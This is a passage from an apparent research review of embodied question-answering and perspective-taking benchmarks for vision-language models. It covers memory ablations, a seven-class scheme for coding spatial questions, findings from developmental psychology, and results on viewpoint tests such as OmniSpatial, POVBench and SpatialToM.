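GraphEQA's 17-point lead over Explore-EQA doesn't measure the value of its memory, because the two agents also explore and stop differently, and GraphEQA received perfect object outlines from the simulator for building its graph. The version of GraphEQA with images alone explored at random and stopped after one planning step on average, so removing the graph changed more than the memory. *SuperNav-1.5* (2026) has a similar limitation. Nearly all the agents it compares use GPT-6.1 Sol, but it credits its gain to both its spatial memory and the navigation methods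 that come with it.

*3D-Mem* includes two cleaner comparisons. The first kept the exploration method but replaced the stored images with cropped pictures of single objects, which lowered the score on 184 OpenEQA questions from 52.6% to 47.2%. The second used GOAT-Bench, in which an agent must find several objects in the same building one after another. Erasing the memory after each object lowered the success rate from 69.1% to 58.6%. Only the memory differed in the second comparison, so it is good evidence that memory helps with finding objects.

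The evidence for spatial questions is much weaker. 3D-Mem scored 43.4% on OpenEQA's spatial understanding category, well above the 32.9% with cropped pictures, but GPT-4o scored 40.8% without any images. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 19 questions, in which case 3D-Mem's lead over GPT-4o equals half a correct answer.

When adding a memory raises a model's score, the facts in the memory may not be the cause. The model can also benefit from training on the benchmark's questions or from the presence of extra text. Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?* by giving the model the memory of a different episode. If its answers barely change, it was not using the memory's contents.

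A model with seven billion parameters was trained on the benchmark from *Answering Without Arriving* and given a blank image at the end, so its only source of information about the route was memory. Without any memory, it scored 64.8%. The smaller, untrained model scored 57.4% with replay, so training on the questions helped more than seeing the evidence. A written scene graph raised the larger model's score to 75.9%, with nearly all of the gain on questions about the route, such as which object came into view first.

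The researchers then gave the model the graph both as text and as numerical input from a separate network. Swapping in another episode's text lowered the score by 16.4 points. Swapping the numerical version changed 12 of the 800 answers, which is within the 9 to 12 that changed when the same test was run twice. The model did not use the numerical graph because the text contained the same facts. Without the text, a version with one input per object did use its graph, and a swap lowered its score on route questions by 6.5 points.

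*How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory for Embodied Question Answering?* (Pandey, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tests the memory without a language model, using fixed rules that either read the answer from the graph or return no answer. The rules answered at most 39.9% of the questions correctly from the predicted graphs, compared with 97.5% from perfect records of the sampled images. Most of that gap would remain even if the images were described without mistakes. The memory covers every image from the route except the last, and with perfect records of those images the rules scored 80.4%. Filing each object under the room where the agent stood, as the predicted graphs do, lowered this to 59.9%. Always giving the most common training answer for each type of question scored 49.4%, more than the rules scored with any predicted graph.

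The same study tested graph memory on real video, using the debiased version of VSI-Bench. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 47.3% with video images alone, 44.0% when it also received a graph of the room, and 43.8% when the graph was of a different room. The correct graph therefore gave almost no advantage over a wrong one, and the extra text may have lowered the score simply by making the input longer.

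## Sorting questions by the spatial skill they need

Once an agent has found the right place to look, it may need only colour recognition to answer a question. Readers therefore have to check what each question requires to judge what a score means for spatial reasoning. OpenEQA's labels are a poor guide to this. *open eqa v0*, a copy of the benchmark's question file, labels "What is to the left of the mirror?" as spatial understanding, but labels the same question about a downstairs mirror in another home as object recognition.

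### Seven classes

| Class | What the agent must work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | what something is, or what it is like | "What color is the car?" (EQA) |
| 2 | where something is in the camera's own view | "What is to the left of the dining table?" (OpenEQA) |
| 3 | a relation between objects that holds from anywhere | "What is above the piano?" (OpenEQA) |
| 4 | a distance or a size | "Can two adults fit on the bed?" (OpenEQA) |
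| 5 | a layout that no single view shows | "What is between the kitchen and the stairway up?" (OpenEQA) |
| 6 | a direction from an imagined position and heading | "Which room is directly behind me?", from someone watching TV on the couch (OpenEQA) |
| 7 | what another person sees, or calls "left" | "Pick up the watermelon on my right." (EmbodiedEval) |

The watermelon instruction comes from Cheng (2026), in *EmbodiedEval*, which covers another embodied benchmark and labels the item as perspective-taking.

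To code an item, go through these questions in order and stop at the first "yes":

1. Does the answer depend on what a person in the scene sees, or on that person's left and right? Class 7.
2. Does the wording put someone at a position and heading of their own, and ask about a direction from there? Class 6.
3. Does the agent have to combine rooms, floors or parts of a route that cannot appear in one image? Class 5.
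4. Does the answer turn on how big or far away something is, or whether it fits? Class 4.
5. Would the answer change if the camera moved to the other side of the objects? Class 2.
6. Does the answer depend on how objects are arranged? Class 3.
7. If none of these applies, the item is class 1.

The classes are not numbered in order of difficulty. Judging whether a desk fits in a bedroom (class 4) may well be harder than saying which room is behind a couch (class 6).

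### Working out a direction from somewhere else

Only classes 6 and 7 require the agent to change its frame of reference. *LeRF* (Xiao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses three axes, pointing front, left and up. On a floor plan, two axes are enough, and the remaining steps are arithmetic.

Suppose I stand at (0, 0) and face north. Another person stands at (0, 4) and faces south, towards me. A mug is at (1, 2). The first number is metres east and the second is metres north. The mug's direction from the other person takes three steps:

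1. Subtract the person's position from the mug's: (1, 2) − (0, 4) = (1, −2). This is the offset.
2. Write down the person's axes. Facing south, their forward axis is (0, −1) and their right axis is (−1, 0), which points west.
3. Project the offset on each axis by multiplying matching numbers and adding. Forward gives 1 × 0 + (−2) × (−1) = 2. Right gives 1 × (−1) + (−2) × 0 = −1.

The mug is 2 metres ahead of the other person and 1 metre to their left, and it is 2 metres ahead of me and 1 metre to my right. For a heading θ, in degrees clockwise from north, the forward axis is (sin θ, cos θ) and the right axis is (cos θ, −sin θ).

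Two more viewers show why swapping left and right is not a substitute for this calculation:

| Viewer | Position | Facing | Offset to the mug | Ahead | To the side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Me | (0, 0) | north | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 right |
| Person opposite me | (0, 4) | south | (1, −2) | 2 | 1 left |
| Person opposite, further east | (3, 4) | south | (−2, −2) | 2 | 2 right |
| Person beside me, facing me | (3, 0) | west | (−2, 2) | 2 | 2 right |

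Swapping left and right gives the wrong answer even for the person at (3, 4), who faces south like the person opposite me but stands on the other side of the mug. An agent therefore needs to know both the person's position and heading.

The couch question needs only the forward coordinate, since anything with a negative forward coordinate is behind the viewer. Answering which way to turn for the kitchen would also need the sideways coordinate. If the couch is at (0, 0) and faces north, and the kitchen is at (−3, −4), the kitchen is 4 metres behind and 3 metres to the left, so the shorter turn is about 143 degrees to the left.

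Answers in classes 3 and 4 are the same for all four viewers, because the mug stays on the same table and at the same distance from the sugar bowl. In class 2 the image is already projected from the camera's viewpoint, so things on the camera's right appear on the right of the image.

Judging whether another person can see the mug is simpler, because it doesn't require a left-right axis. They can see it if it is within their field of view and nothing blocks the straight line between them and the mug. A cereal box at (0.5, 3), halfway between the mug and the person opposite, would hide the mug from them but not from me.

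LeRF, a method for training vision-language models, avoids the arithmetic. The model predicts where the reference person's or object's axes would appear in the image, a small program draws them there, and the model reads the direction from the drawing. The model also learns when to skip this step. About a fifth of the examples in the first training stage are questions about counting, positions in the image and directions from the camera, which don't need a new frame of reference. OmniSpatial, one of LeRF's test sets, similarly separates questions by whether they use the viewpoint of the camera, a person or object in the scene, or an imagined observer.

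### Evidence from psychology

Psychologists studied these skills in people long before anyone built an embodied benchmark, and their results help to place the boundaries between the classes.

Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder described the best-known experiment on perspective-taking in *The Child's Conception of Space* (1948). Children between about four and twelve sat in front of a tabletop model of three mountains, which differed in colour and had snow, a house or a red cross on top. The experimenter put a doll at another side of the model and asked what the doll could see. The children answered by picking one of ten pictures or by arranging cardboard mountains. In a third version, they were given a picture and placed the doll where it would have that view. Children younger than about seven tended to give their own view as the doll's, and children answered reliably only at about nine or ten.

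The three mountains demand several things at once, including keeping track of three objects and comparing many pictures. John Flavell and colleagues looked for simpler abilities within the task. In *Young Children's Knowledge about Visual Perception* (1981), they distinguished two levels:

- At level 1, a child understands that another person may see something the child does not. A typical test uses an upright card with a cat on one side and a dog on the other, with the child and the experimenter on opposite sides.
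- At level 2, a child understands that one thing can look different to two people who both see it. Here a picture of a turtle lies flat on the table, so that it looks upright from one side and upside down from the other.

Three-year-olds did well on level 1 tasks and poorly on level 2 tasks.

Pascale Michelon and Jeffrey Zacks found a similar division in adults. In *Two Kinds of Visual Perspective Taking* (2006), participants looked at pictures of a figure among several objects and answered questions as quickly as they could. When they judged whether an object was to the figure's left or right, they took longer the more the figure's viewpoint was turned from their own, which suggests that they mentally moved themselves into the figure's position. When they judged whether the figure could see an object, the angle mattered little, but they took longer the farther the object was from the figure,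 as if tracing the line of sight.

Class 7 therefore contains two skills, which coders should record separately, for example as 7a (what another person can see) and 7b (what that person calls "left"). An agent could solve a benchmark made up of 7a items by checking for obstacles along the person's line of sight, without judging left and right. Class 7b needs the same change of viewpoint as class 6, but the agent has to read the position and heading from the person's body or face instead of getting them from the question's wording.

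Mental rotation, in which a person imagines an object turning while their own viewpoint stays fixed, can also be confused with perspective-taking, in which they imagine moving while the scene stays fixed. The two are geometrically equivalent, since turning the scene to the left around a viewer has the same effect as turning the viewer to the right. In *A Dissociation Between Mental Rotation and Perspective-Taking Spatial Abilities* (2004), Mary Hegarty and David Waller gave participants several tests of each to find out whether people treat them as one skill. One perspective-taking test shows a page of scattered objects. The participant imagines standing at one of them, facing another, and marks the direction of a third.

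A model with two separate abilities fitted the scores better than a model with one. The separation held regardless of test format, both for small scenes that participants could see and for large places they had to imagine. The two abilities were still strongly correlated, so someone good at one was usually good at the other. Puzzles about rotated shapes are therefore related to class 6 but cannot replace it.

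These findings are about people. A program that stores coordinates can find every answer with the same three steps, so level 2 will not necessarily be harder for it than level 1. Benchmarks still need to report the skills separately.

### Coding EQA and ALFRED

EQA is easy to code because each of its nine question types is a fixed sentence pattern:

| Question type | Class | In version 1 |
|---|---|---|
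| location, color, color_room | 1 | yes |
| preposition | 3 | yes |
| existence, logical | 1 | no |
| count | 1, or 5 if no view shows the whole room | no |
| room_count | 5 | no |
| distance | 4 | no |

To answer location questions, the agent only has to recognise the room around the object, and Das and colleagues themselves describe the skill as scene recognition. A coder might still put these questions in class 3, because a piano is "in" the living room from any viewpoint.

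About 97% of version 1's questions are class 1 and 3% are class 3, because the entropy filter removed most preposition questions. Restoring the five unused types would add classes 4 and 5. The distance questions could be demanding, since Das and colleagues note that the agent may have to remember where three objects were if it can't see them all at once. None of the nine types belongs to class 2, 6 or 7.

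ALFRED has instructions instead of questions, so its classes depend on which parts of an instruction affect the score. For "Put a hot potato slice on the counter", the agent must recognise a potato slice and a counter and know that the slice is hot (class 1), and the slice must end up on the counter (class 3). The other task types follow the same pattern, with objects that are clean, cold or inside something.

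The step-by-step instructions add many class 2 phrases, such as the coffee maker "on the right", but the final check doesn't test them. The agent does use a basic form of class 2 when it marks an object's pixels in its camera image.

ESCAPE's success rate on ALFRED is much lower without its stored map, which shows that the benchmark depends heavily on class 5 even though no goal condition tests it directly.

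### Coding OpenEQA's spatial questions

The questions in OpenEQA are free text, so each one must be classified individually. The active setting uses the 557 questions about scanned homes from HM3D, according to the OpenEQA project page, and 69 of them are labeled "spatial understanding".

I made the count below from the wording of the questions and their accepted answers, without using the videos. No second person has checked it.

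| Class | Questions | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10% | "How many basins does the sink have?" |
| 2 | 9 | 13% | "What is to the left of the staircase?" |
| 3 | 31 | 45% | "What is on top of the washing machine?" |
| 4 | 15 | 22% | "Is there room for a desk in the bedroom?" |
| 5 | 4 | 6% | "what floor is the laundry room on" |
| 6 | 3 | 4% | a drink beside someone watching TV |
| 7 | 0 | 0% | none |

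Only three of the 69 questions, or 4%, clearly need an imagined viewpoint:

- Someone watches TV from the left-hand chair in the living room. Would they put a drink on their right or their left? (The right.)
- Someone goes down the stairs and straight into the TV room, turns left at the door and walks on to the last room. Which room is it? (The restroom.)
- Someone stands in front of the TV, turns left and enters a room. Which room is it? (The studio.)

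Three more questions are borderline. One asks whether a person in the dining room could talk to someone cooking in the kitchen, a second asks whether the back legs of a dining chair would stand on wood or carpet, and a third asks what is across from the stairs as one comes down. The table puts them in classes 5, 4 and 3, respectively. Moving all three to class 6 would raise that class's share to 9%.

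Even the three clear cases are weak tests. The drink question has two possible answers, and a model could guess that a side table usually stands between two chairs, which puts it to the right of the left-hand one. The question also doesn't specify the viewpoint from which the chair is on the left. From the television, the other chair is on the left, so the answer could change.

The two route questions need imagination only when the agent works from a recorded tour. In the active setting, it can walk down the stairs, turn left and look. Similarly, a robot could answer the couch question by standing beside the couch, facing the television and turning around. A question's class therefore depends partly on what the agent is allowed to do, and anyone classifying the questions in a benchmark with two settings should classify them separately for each. A designer who wants to test perspective-taking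 in a mobile agent has to keep it from going to the position in the question.

OpenEQA also labels at least one viewpoint question "world knowledge". In it, a person sitting in the living room armchair asks which animal they can touch with their right hand, and the answer is an elephant. Including this one, four of the 557 active questions clearly belong to class 6. An agent that got all four completely wrong would lose at most 0.7 percentage points of its overall score, which is too little to notice.

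The couch question is not among the 69, so the remaining 1,079 questions, set in ScanNet rooms, probably include a few more of its kind. The first four spatial questions from ScanNet in the file give less reason to expect this. Two ask where something is, with the answers "In the corner" and "Above the trashcan", and two ask whether there is space on or under a table. Majumdar and colleagues give another ScanNet example, "Can 10 people sit in this room?", which belongs to class 4.

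### Guessing and unstated viewpoints

The coding also helps explain why models without images did so well on this category. Of the 69 questions, 23 have only two possible answers, and guessing at random on those would earn about 17 points out of 100 for the whole category. Majumdar and colleagues report that GPT-4 without images scored 37.7% on the spatial questions in the active setting, compared with 39.5% for GPT-4V on a subset and 84.8% for people.

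The answers in Class 4 are especially easy to guess. All 15 questions offer two answers, and 14 are yes/no questions, ten of which have the answer "yes". None requires a measurement. An agent that always answered "yes" would score fairly well without judging size. Cheng's examples include a better question, the straight-line distance from the front door to the TV, which few models would get right by guessing.

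Some of the nine questions in class 2, such as "What is to the left of the dining table?", leave the frame of reference unstated, as the kitchen pass-through question does. Others avoid this problem because they ask about a mirror or a whiteboard on a wall, which people can view from only one side.

Another 11 questions that use "left" or "right" are labeled "object recognition", which is more than the number of class 2 questions in the spatial category. Two of them ask what is to the left and right of a toilet, and the accepted answers are a radiator and a bathtub. The question writer was probably facing the toilet, so the answers would be reversed for someone sitting on it. A model that answered from the sitter's point of view would identify both objects correctly but get both questions wrong.

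Coders should mark such items as "frame unstated" instead of forcing them into class 2 or class 6. It also helps to have two people code the items separately, with access to the videos, and to publish how often they agree. Most disagreements will probably be about whether an item belongs in class 3 or class 5. "What is across the dishwasher?" is class 3 if one image shows both sides of the kitchen and class 5 if the agent has to turn around, so coders can't classify it from the wording alone.

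### What the three benchmarks cover

| Class | EQA version 1 | ALFRED | OpenEQA, active questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recognition | nearly everything | covered | covered |
| 2. Camera's own view | omitted | barely touched: the agent marks objects, but the check ignores "left" and "right" | covered, often with the frame unstated |
| 3. Relations from anywhere | barely touched | covered, as "in" and "on" | covered |
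| 4. Distance and size | omitted | barely touched: the agent must get within reach | covered, but only with two-answer questions |
| 5. Layout from several views | omitted from the questions, though the search may need it | needed for success, without its own score | barely touched |
| 6. Imagined position and heading | omitted | omitted | barely touched |
| 7. Another person's view | omitted | omitted | omitted |

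An agent could therefore score high on any of the three without being able to take another viewpoint. EQA and ALFRED allow this because of how they are designed. OpenEQA has too few questions like the one about the armchair, which a researcher could fix by writing more.

Class 7 would take more work, because it needs a person in the scene whose position and heading the agent can see. ALFRED's rooms contain no people, and the only person described as visible in OpenEQA's 557 active questions is a man in a mirror, in a question about what kind of pants he is wearing. Cheng's benchmark includes instructions from a person whose right may differ from the agent's. It also includes the question "What is the object I am pointing at?", which an agent can answer only by following the direction of the person's arm.

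## Testing whether a model can take another viewpoint

EQA and ALFRED never require an agent to take another viewpoint, and OpenEQA requires it in only a few questions. Most of the evidence on this skill therefore comes from separate question sets for vision-language models. In these, the model receives pictures, a video or a scan of a place and must answer from a position other than the camera's.

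| Test | What the model receives | Viewpoint the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| SQA3D | a scanned room | a position and heading described in words |
| VSI-Bench (direction and route questions) | a video of a room | beside one object, facing another |
| MindCube | a few views of one place | a position or movement to imagine |
| All-Angles Bench | several views of one scene | an observer the question specifies |
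| ViewSpatial-Bench (person questions) | a picture | a person in the picture |
| 3DSRBench (orientation questions) | a picture | an object's own front and sides |
| OmniSpatial (perspective questions) | a picture | the camera, someone or something in the scene, or an imagined observer |
| POVBench | up to 30 pictures of a house | a speaker whose position follows from what they were doing |
| SpatialToM | pictures or video from one agent | a second agent in the same home |

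### Tests that state the viewpoint

SQA3D questions, such as "What is on my right?", come with a description of where the speaker stands and which way they face. A model could answer them with the same subtraction and projection as in the mug example. The scores are weak evidence that models do this, because LEO did almost as well with the text alone.

According to *SpatialDuet* (2026), VSI-Bench has eight types of question, and its videos come from three collections of indoor recordings. Two of the types involve a change of viewpoint. A relative-direction question might ask whether the sofa is to the left or right of someone who stands by the stove and faces the window. A route question is about getting from one place to another, so left and right change at every turn. Other types ask for counts, sizes and distances, and a numerical answer earns more credit the closer it is to the correct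 value. A model can therefore raise its overall score substantially without getting better at taking viewpoints.

MindCube questions are about relations that none of the supplied views shows directly. The model has to combine the views into one layout, and some questions also involve an imagined movement. All-Angles Bench also combines several views with a stated observer.

Tests with single pictures are easier to inspect because a reader can see what the camera sees. One example from Xiao and colleagues asks whether a person in red shorts is to the left or right of a person with red gloves, from the viewpoint of the person with the gloves. The person in red shorts is on the left of the picture, but the correct answer is "right". Another example asks how many people are on a cat's right. The answer is two, but the other models in the paper's comparison counted one.

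OmniSpatial's perspective questions fall into the three groups listed in the table. An imagined observer in these questions might be someone standing in front of the refrigerator. The published percentages are consistent with groups of 102, 376 and 83 questions. For ViewSpatial-Bench's two tasks involving a person, the percentages are consistent with 996 questions about which way the person faces and 842 about where things are from that person's position.

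### From 43% to 96% in six months

The best models have improved quickly on direction questions. In *S-Agent 2.0*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on ReVSI, a newer benchmark with the same kinds of question as VSI-Bench. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-6 in September.

| System | Relative direction | Route planning | Average of all seven types |
|---|---|---|---|
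| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 33.3% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.0% | 63.9% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.3% | 77.8% | 77.0% |
| GPT-6 | 95.7% | 86.1% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63.8% | 61.1% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with S-Agent 2.0's tools | 95.2% | 94.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with S-Agent 2.0's tools | 97.6% | 97.2% | 90.5% |

All the route-planning scores in this table are multiples of one thirty-sixth, so there are probably only 36 such questions, of which GPT-6 missed five. The direction scores fit a set of 207 questions, of which GPT-6 missed nine. Relative direction was among GPT-5.4's weakest question types and is GPT-6's strongest. GPT-6 scores lowest, at 72.5%, on absolute-distance questions, which require measurement but no change of viewpoint.

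Scores on VSI-Bench itself have risen too, but they are harder to interpret. *SpatialSpeak* (2026) lists 34.0 for GPT-4o and 45.4 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reports 73.0 for its own four-billion-parameter model. *SpatialMind* (2026) reports 72.3 for a ten-billion-parameter model. Both small models are trained for spatial questions, and Brown and colleagues showed that similar training can raise VSI-Bench scores almost as much without the video as with it. A high VSI-Bench score also does not always carry over to ReVSI. Cambrian-S-7B scores about 67% on VSI-Bench, according to *SpatialDuet*, but 49.1% on ReVSI and 48.5% on ReVSI's direction questions.

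The broadest comparison with people is *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, a survey of 55 computer-vision benchmarks by Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026). On two-dimensional spatial reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0 and people 95.8. On reasoning in three dimensions and across several views, Astra scored 89.6 and people 94.1, while the other five models scored between 66.8 and 77.2. The survey includes OmniSpatial and a small version of MindCube, but Rasheed and colleagues publish only the average for each group of benchmarks, so Astra could trail people by much more than 4.5 points on the items that require another viewpoint.

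MindCube scores also depend heavily on the software around the model. Gong and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B inside five systems that give it tools for measuring scenes, and its MindCube score ranged from 58.6% to 88.3%.

### Answering from the camera's own view

When a question specifies someone else's viewpoint, models often answer from the camera's instead. OmniSpatial's three groups of questions show how much accuracy changes with the viewpoint:

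| Model | Camera's viewpoint | Person or object in the scene | Imagined observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 81.4% | 55.9% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 83.3% | 49.7% | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 84.3% | 48.1% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.2% | 47.1% | 44.6% |

GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy falls by 25 to 28 points when the viewpoint is not the camera's. A small, nine-billion-parameter model does about as well as Claude Sonnet 5 in every column, which suggests general ability helps little with this problem. More reasoning effort didn't reliably help either. Moving from medium to high effort, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 5.6 points on viewpoints in the scene and lost 3.6 on imagined ones, a difference of three questions. These are mid-2026 models, and GPT-6's results on ReVSI suggest it would do better.

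A lower score on questions from another viewpoint doesn't by itself prove that a model used the camera's view, since those questions may be harder. Counting how often the model answers from its own view gives better evidence. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, gave nine leading models the Director Task, a psychology experiment in which someone must follow a director's requests while ignoring objects the director cannot see. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models chose according to their own view on 78% of trials, as children tend to. Several models did much better when they could reason first. The Director Task is a level 1 test, so this error is not limited to questions about left and right.

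*Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (Gu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) classified 300 errors that three models made on questions about real videos. Perspective and reference-frame errors made up 23.7% of them, second only to mistakes about where and when things happened. In one case, the models misjudged where a golf ball ended up relative to the person named in the question.

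The models could usually identify the visual details they needed. Gu and colleagues paired 200 questions with simpler ones about a detail needed for the answer. Six of the seven models they tested answered 70.5% to 86.0% of the simpler questions correctly, 32.5 to 50.5 percentage points more than on the original questions. On the whole benchmark, people averaged 90.6% and the best of 27 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 57.3%, though that model dates from 2025.

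On ViewSpatial-Bench, GPT-5.6-Terra correctly answered 77.2% of the questions about where things lie from a person's position but only 45.1% of those about which way a person is facing. This gap is puzzling because working out someone's left requires knowing which way they face. Qwen3.5-9B, a weaker model, scored 56.2% on the facing questions. GPT-5.6-Terra may use a different convention from the benchmark's for naming the direction a person faces.

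### Imagined scenes and drawn axes

APC, a method from 2025, is meant to correct the camera-view error by building the other viewpoint explicitly. Separate vision programs find the objects in a picture and estimate their positions. APC turns these into a rough three-dimensional scene, rotates and shifts the scene so that the person or object whose viewpoint is needed is at the origin, and gives the result to the vision-language model. The model then only has to answer a question about its own left and right.

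Xiao and colleagues used APC as a baseline for LeRF, their own method, which draws the reference person's or object's axes on the picture. They ran both with the same base model:

| System | OmniSpatial, camera | OmniSpatial, in the scene | OmniSpatial, imagined | ViewSpatial, where things lie | ViewSpatial, which way someone faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.2% | 47.1% | 44.6% | 65.5% | 56.2% |
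| With APC | 42.2% | 27.7% | 30.1% | 37.5% | 59.3% |
| With LeRF training | 74.3% | 54.0% | 55.7% | 74.2% | 61.9% |

APC made the model worse at everything except judging which way someone faces. It always changes the viewpoint, even when the question is about the camera's own view, which helps explain the 38-point loss in the first column. The model also lost 14 to 28 points on questions that did need a new viewpoint, so mistakes by the vision programs probably carried over into the answers. Each question took about six minutes with APC, compared with 77 seconds for the model alone. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, on tests they selected, so they are not a fair estimate of APC at its best.

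LeRF trains a model in two stages. The model first learns to predict axes from datasets that record the poses of people and objects. It then trains on about 8,000 perspective questions and receives a reward only for correct final answers. Accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points on viewpoints in the scene, 11.1 on imagined viewpoints and 8.7 on locations relative to a person. It fell by 5.9 points on the camera's own viewpoint, or about six questions out of 102.

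Xiao and colleagues ran three controls that help explain these gains:

- **When the model draws.** It drew axes for 2.9% of the camera questions and more than 84% of the others. The loss on camera questions therefore comes mostly from the training, since it hardly ever drew on them.
- **Wrong axes.** Rotating the drawn axes by a quarter turn lowered overall accuracy on the perspective questions from 58.0% to 54.1%. The model does use the drawing, but a model that relied on it completely would have lost far more, because a quarter turn swaps "left" for "front" or "back".
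- **No axes.** A version that never saw drawn axes in the second stage or in the test scored 57.2%, compared with 52.8% for the untrained model. Most of the overall gain therefore came from the training. The drawing mattered mainly for imagined observers, where it raised the score from 49.4% to 55.7%, or about five questions.

LeRF's axes are often inaccurate. On pictures of people, all three axes were within 30 degrees of the truth 70% of the time, up from 4% before training. The method also needs a reference object with a recognisable front and works only on still pictures.

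S-Agent 2.0, the system with the highest ReVSI scores, gives a general coding agent commands for reconstructing a scene in three dimensions. The agent can add an imagined observer to this scene, with a position and heading, and compute where an object lies from there. The program returns the result in words such as "left", with the numbers attached. When Gong and colleagues removed the commands for adding and deleting objects and observers, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on ReVSI and by 8.8 on MMSI-Bench, a set of questions about several images of one scene. Removing the stored scene or the worded results reduced accuracy less. The agent still sometimes gives an imagined observer the wrong heading, copied from something else in the scene.

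### When the speaker's position is left out

*Contextual Observer Grounding* (Shirasaka, Zhang and Bisk, 2026) tests whether a model can work out a speaker's position from an ordinary remark, since people rarely say "I am standing at the lamp, facing the bed". Its benchmark, POVBench, uses 47 simulated houses. The model gets up to 30 pictures of each house from a robot's tour and has to pick one and mark the point where the missing object should be. The object is usually not in any of the pictures.

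Each of the 813 items comes in three versions:

- **Inferred:** "While replacing the bulb, I spotted the book to the left of the bed."
- **Stated:** The same sentence, but with "the light bulb on the floor lamp".
- **Given:** "The book was to the left of the bed", with a picture from the speaker's position instead of the tour.

In the first version, the model has to realise that the speaker was at a lamp, find the lamp and the bed in the pictures, work out which side of the bed is on the left as seen from the lamp, and mark a point on that side. Naming the lamp removes the first step, and giving the model the speaker's view removes most of the others.

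The score is the distance between the marked point and the correct one, as a fraction of the picture's width, so lower is better. Shirasaka and colleagues found that MolmoPoint-8B, a model designed for pointing, had the lowest errors in the first two versions, at 0.294 and 0.282. GPT-5.4 did best with the speaker's view, at 0.189. No model's error changed by more than 0.012 between the inferred and stated versions, so guessing what the speaker was standing next to is not the main difficulty.

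POVBench has no human score or chance level, so these numbers are hard to judge. As a rough comparison, a model that always marked the centre of the picture would have an average error of 0.38 if the correct points were spread evenly. Four of the nine systems tested on the inferred version did worse than that, though some of their errors were unrelated to spatial reasoning. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, often gave coordinates on a scale of 0 to 1000 instead of 0 to 511. Always marking the centre would probably do much better than 0.38 in the version with the speaker's view, because the camera points straight at the bed or other landmark and the object is usually close to it. Without running this baseline, we can't tell whether an error of 0.189 is evidence of skill.

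Qwen3-VL-8B's error on the inferred version fell from 0.372 to 0.294 when the prompt told it to define the viewing direction, locate the landmark, list nearby objects and then estimate the point. But it gave a usable answer only 85% of the time, and the average error leaves out the failures. Marking the speaker's position on the pictures made the results slightly worse unless the landmark was marked too.

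Shirasaka and colleagues also used video tours of two real houses to write 34 items per version. People judged whether each marked point was right. The best model, Gemma 4, succeeded on 14 of the 34 items when it had to infer the speaker's view and on 16 of 34 when it was given that view. The researchers did not test GPT-6.

### What another agent can see and know

*SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) puts two agents in the same simulated home. The model sees through the camera of one agent, here called the observer, and answers 1,172 questions about the other, the partner. The 14 question types fall into three groups: 502 questions are about what the partner sees, 530 about what it knows or believes, and 140 about what the observer should do or tell the partner.

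The first group contains both level 1 and level 2 questions, as psychologists define those levels. The levels are unrelated to the paper's tier numbers. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Question type | Level | Questions | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object can the partner see? | 1 | 73 | 82.2% | 75.3% | 53.4% |
| Which object is hidden from it? | 1 | 66 | 71.2% | 65.2% | 48.5% |
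| Which object did it never see? | 1 | 63 | 63.5% | 57.1% | 42.9% |
| Which picture shows its view? | 2 | 100 | 65.0% | 53.0% | 42.0% |
| Which picture has its left and right correct? | 2 | 100 | 84.0% | 77.0% | 56.0% |
| When did it have this view? | 2 | 100 | 81.0% | 77.0% | 60.0% |
| All level 1 | 1 | 202 | 72.8% | 66.3% | 48.5% |
| All level 2 | 2 | 300 | 76.7% | 69.0% | 52.7% |

Three-year-olds find level 1 much easier than level 2, but these models do slightly better on level 2. One reason may be that the level 2 options are pictures. A model can often find the right one by comparing landmarks, such as which wall is behind the toilet, without imagining the scene from the partner's side. The level 1 questions require tracing lines of sight past furniture, and one type requires doing so at several moments in a row. The purest level 2 type, in which all four pictures show the same object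 from different positions, is the hardest of the three for every model in the table.

In a pilot with 70 questions, five of each type, people averaged 93.6%. The best model result on the same questions was 75.7%, from Gemini 4 Argon when it kept written notes during the video. The people were members of the research team, so others might score lower. Even so, the 18-point gap is four times Astra's gap in the survey by Rasheed and colleagues, which suggests that models still have a lot of trouble taking the viewpoint of someone who moves around.

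Questions about beliefs test memory as well as perspective-taking. In one, two identical bottles stand on two desks. The partner doesn't see the observer pick one up, but later sees that bottle arrive elsewhere. The model has to work out where the partner thinks the left-hand bottle is. Because the bottles are identical, the correct answer is that the partner can't be sure. GPT-6 Astra answered 22.9% of such questions correctly, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Gemini 4 Argon scored 42.9%, or 71.4% with its written notes. Astra scored 96.3% on questions that require reasoning from the partner's actions. For example, if the partner's rule is to collect every bottle it finds and it leaves the fridge without one, the fridge had none.

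### Geometry in words

One objection to these tests is that a language model could solve many of them as arithmetic if given positions and headings as text. Yin and colleagues tested this with Astra on 280 of their questions, keeping any still pictures but replacing the videos with written records of every object's position, the cameras' positions and headings, and the agents' actions.

With the records, Astra's score rose from 61.1% to 87.1%. It scored between 85% and 100% on each of the six types of question about what the partner sees, with 20 questions per type. Astra can therefore change the frame of reference when it has the facts, and it loses most of its points in getting those facts from pictures. A robot has to get the facts itself, so a test that supplies coordinates in text leaves out the harder part of the task. Even with the records, Astra scored only 45% on questions about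 changing beliefs and 50% on working out which of two objects the partner means.

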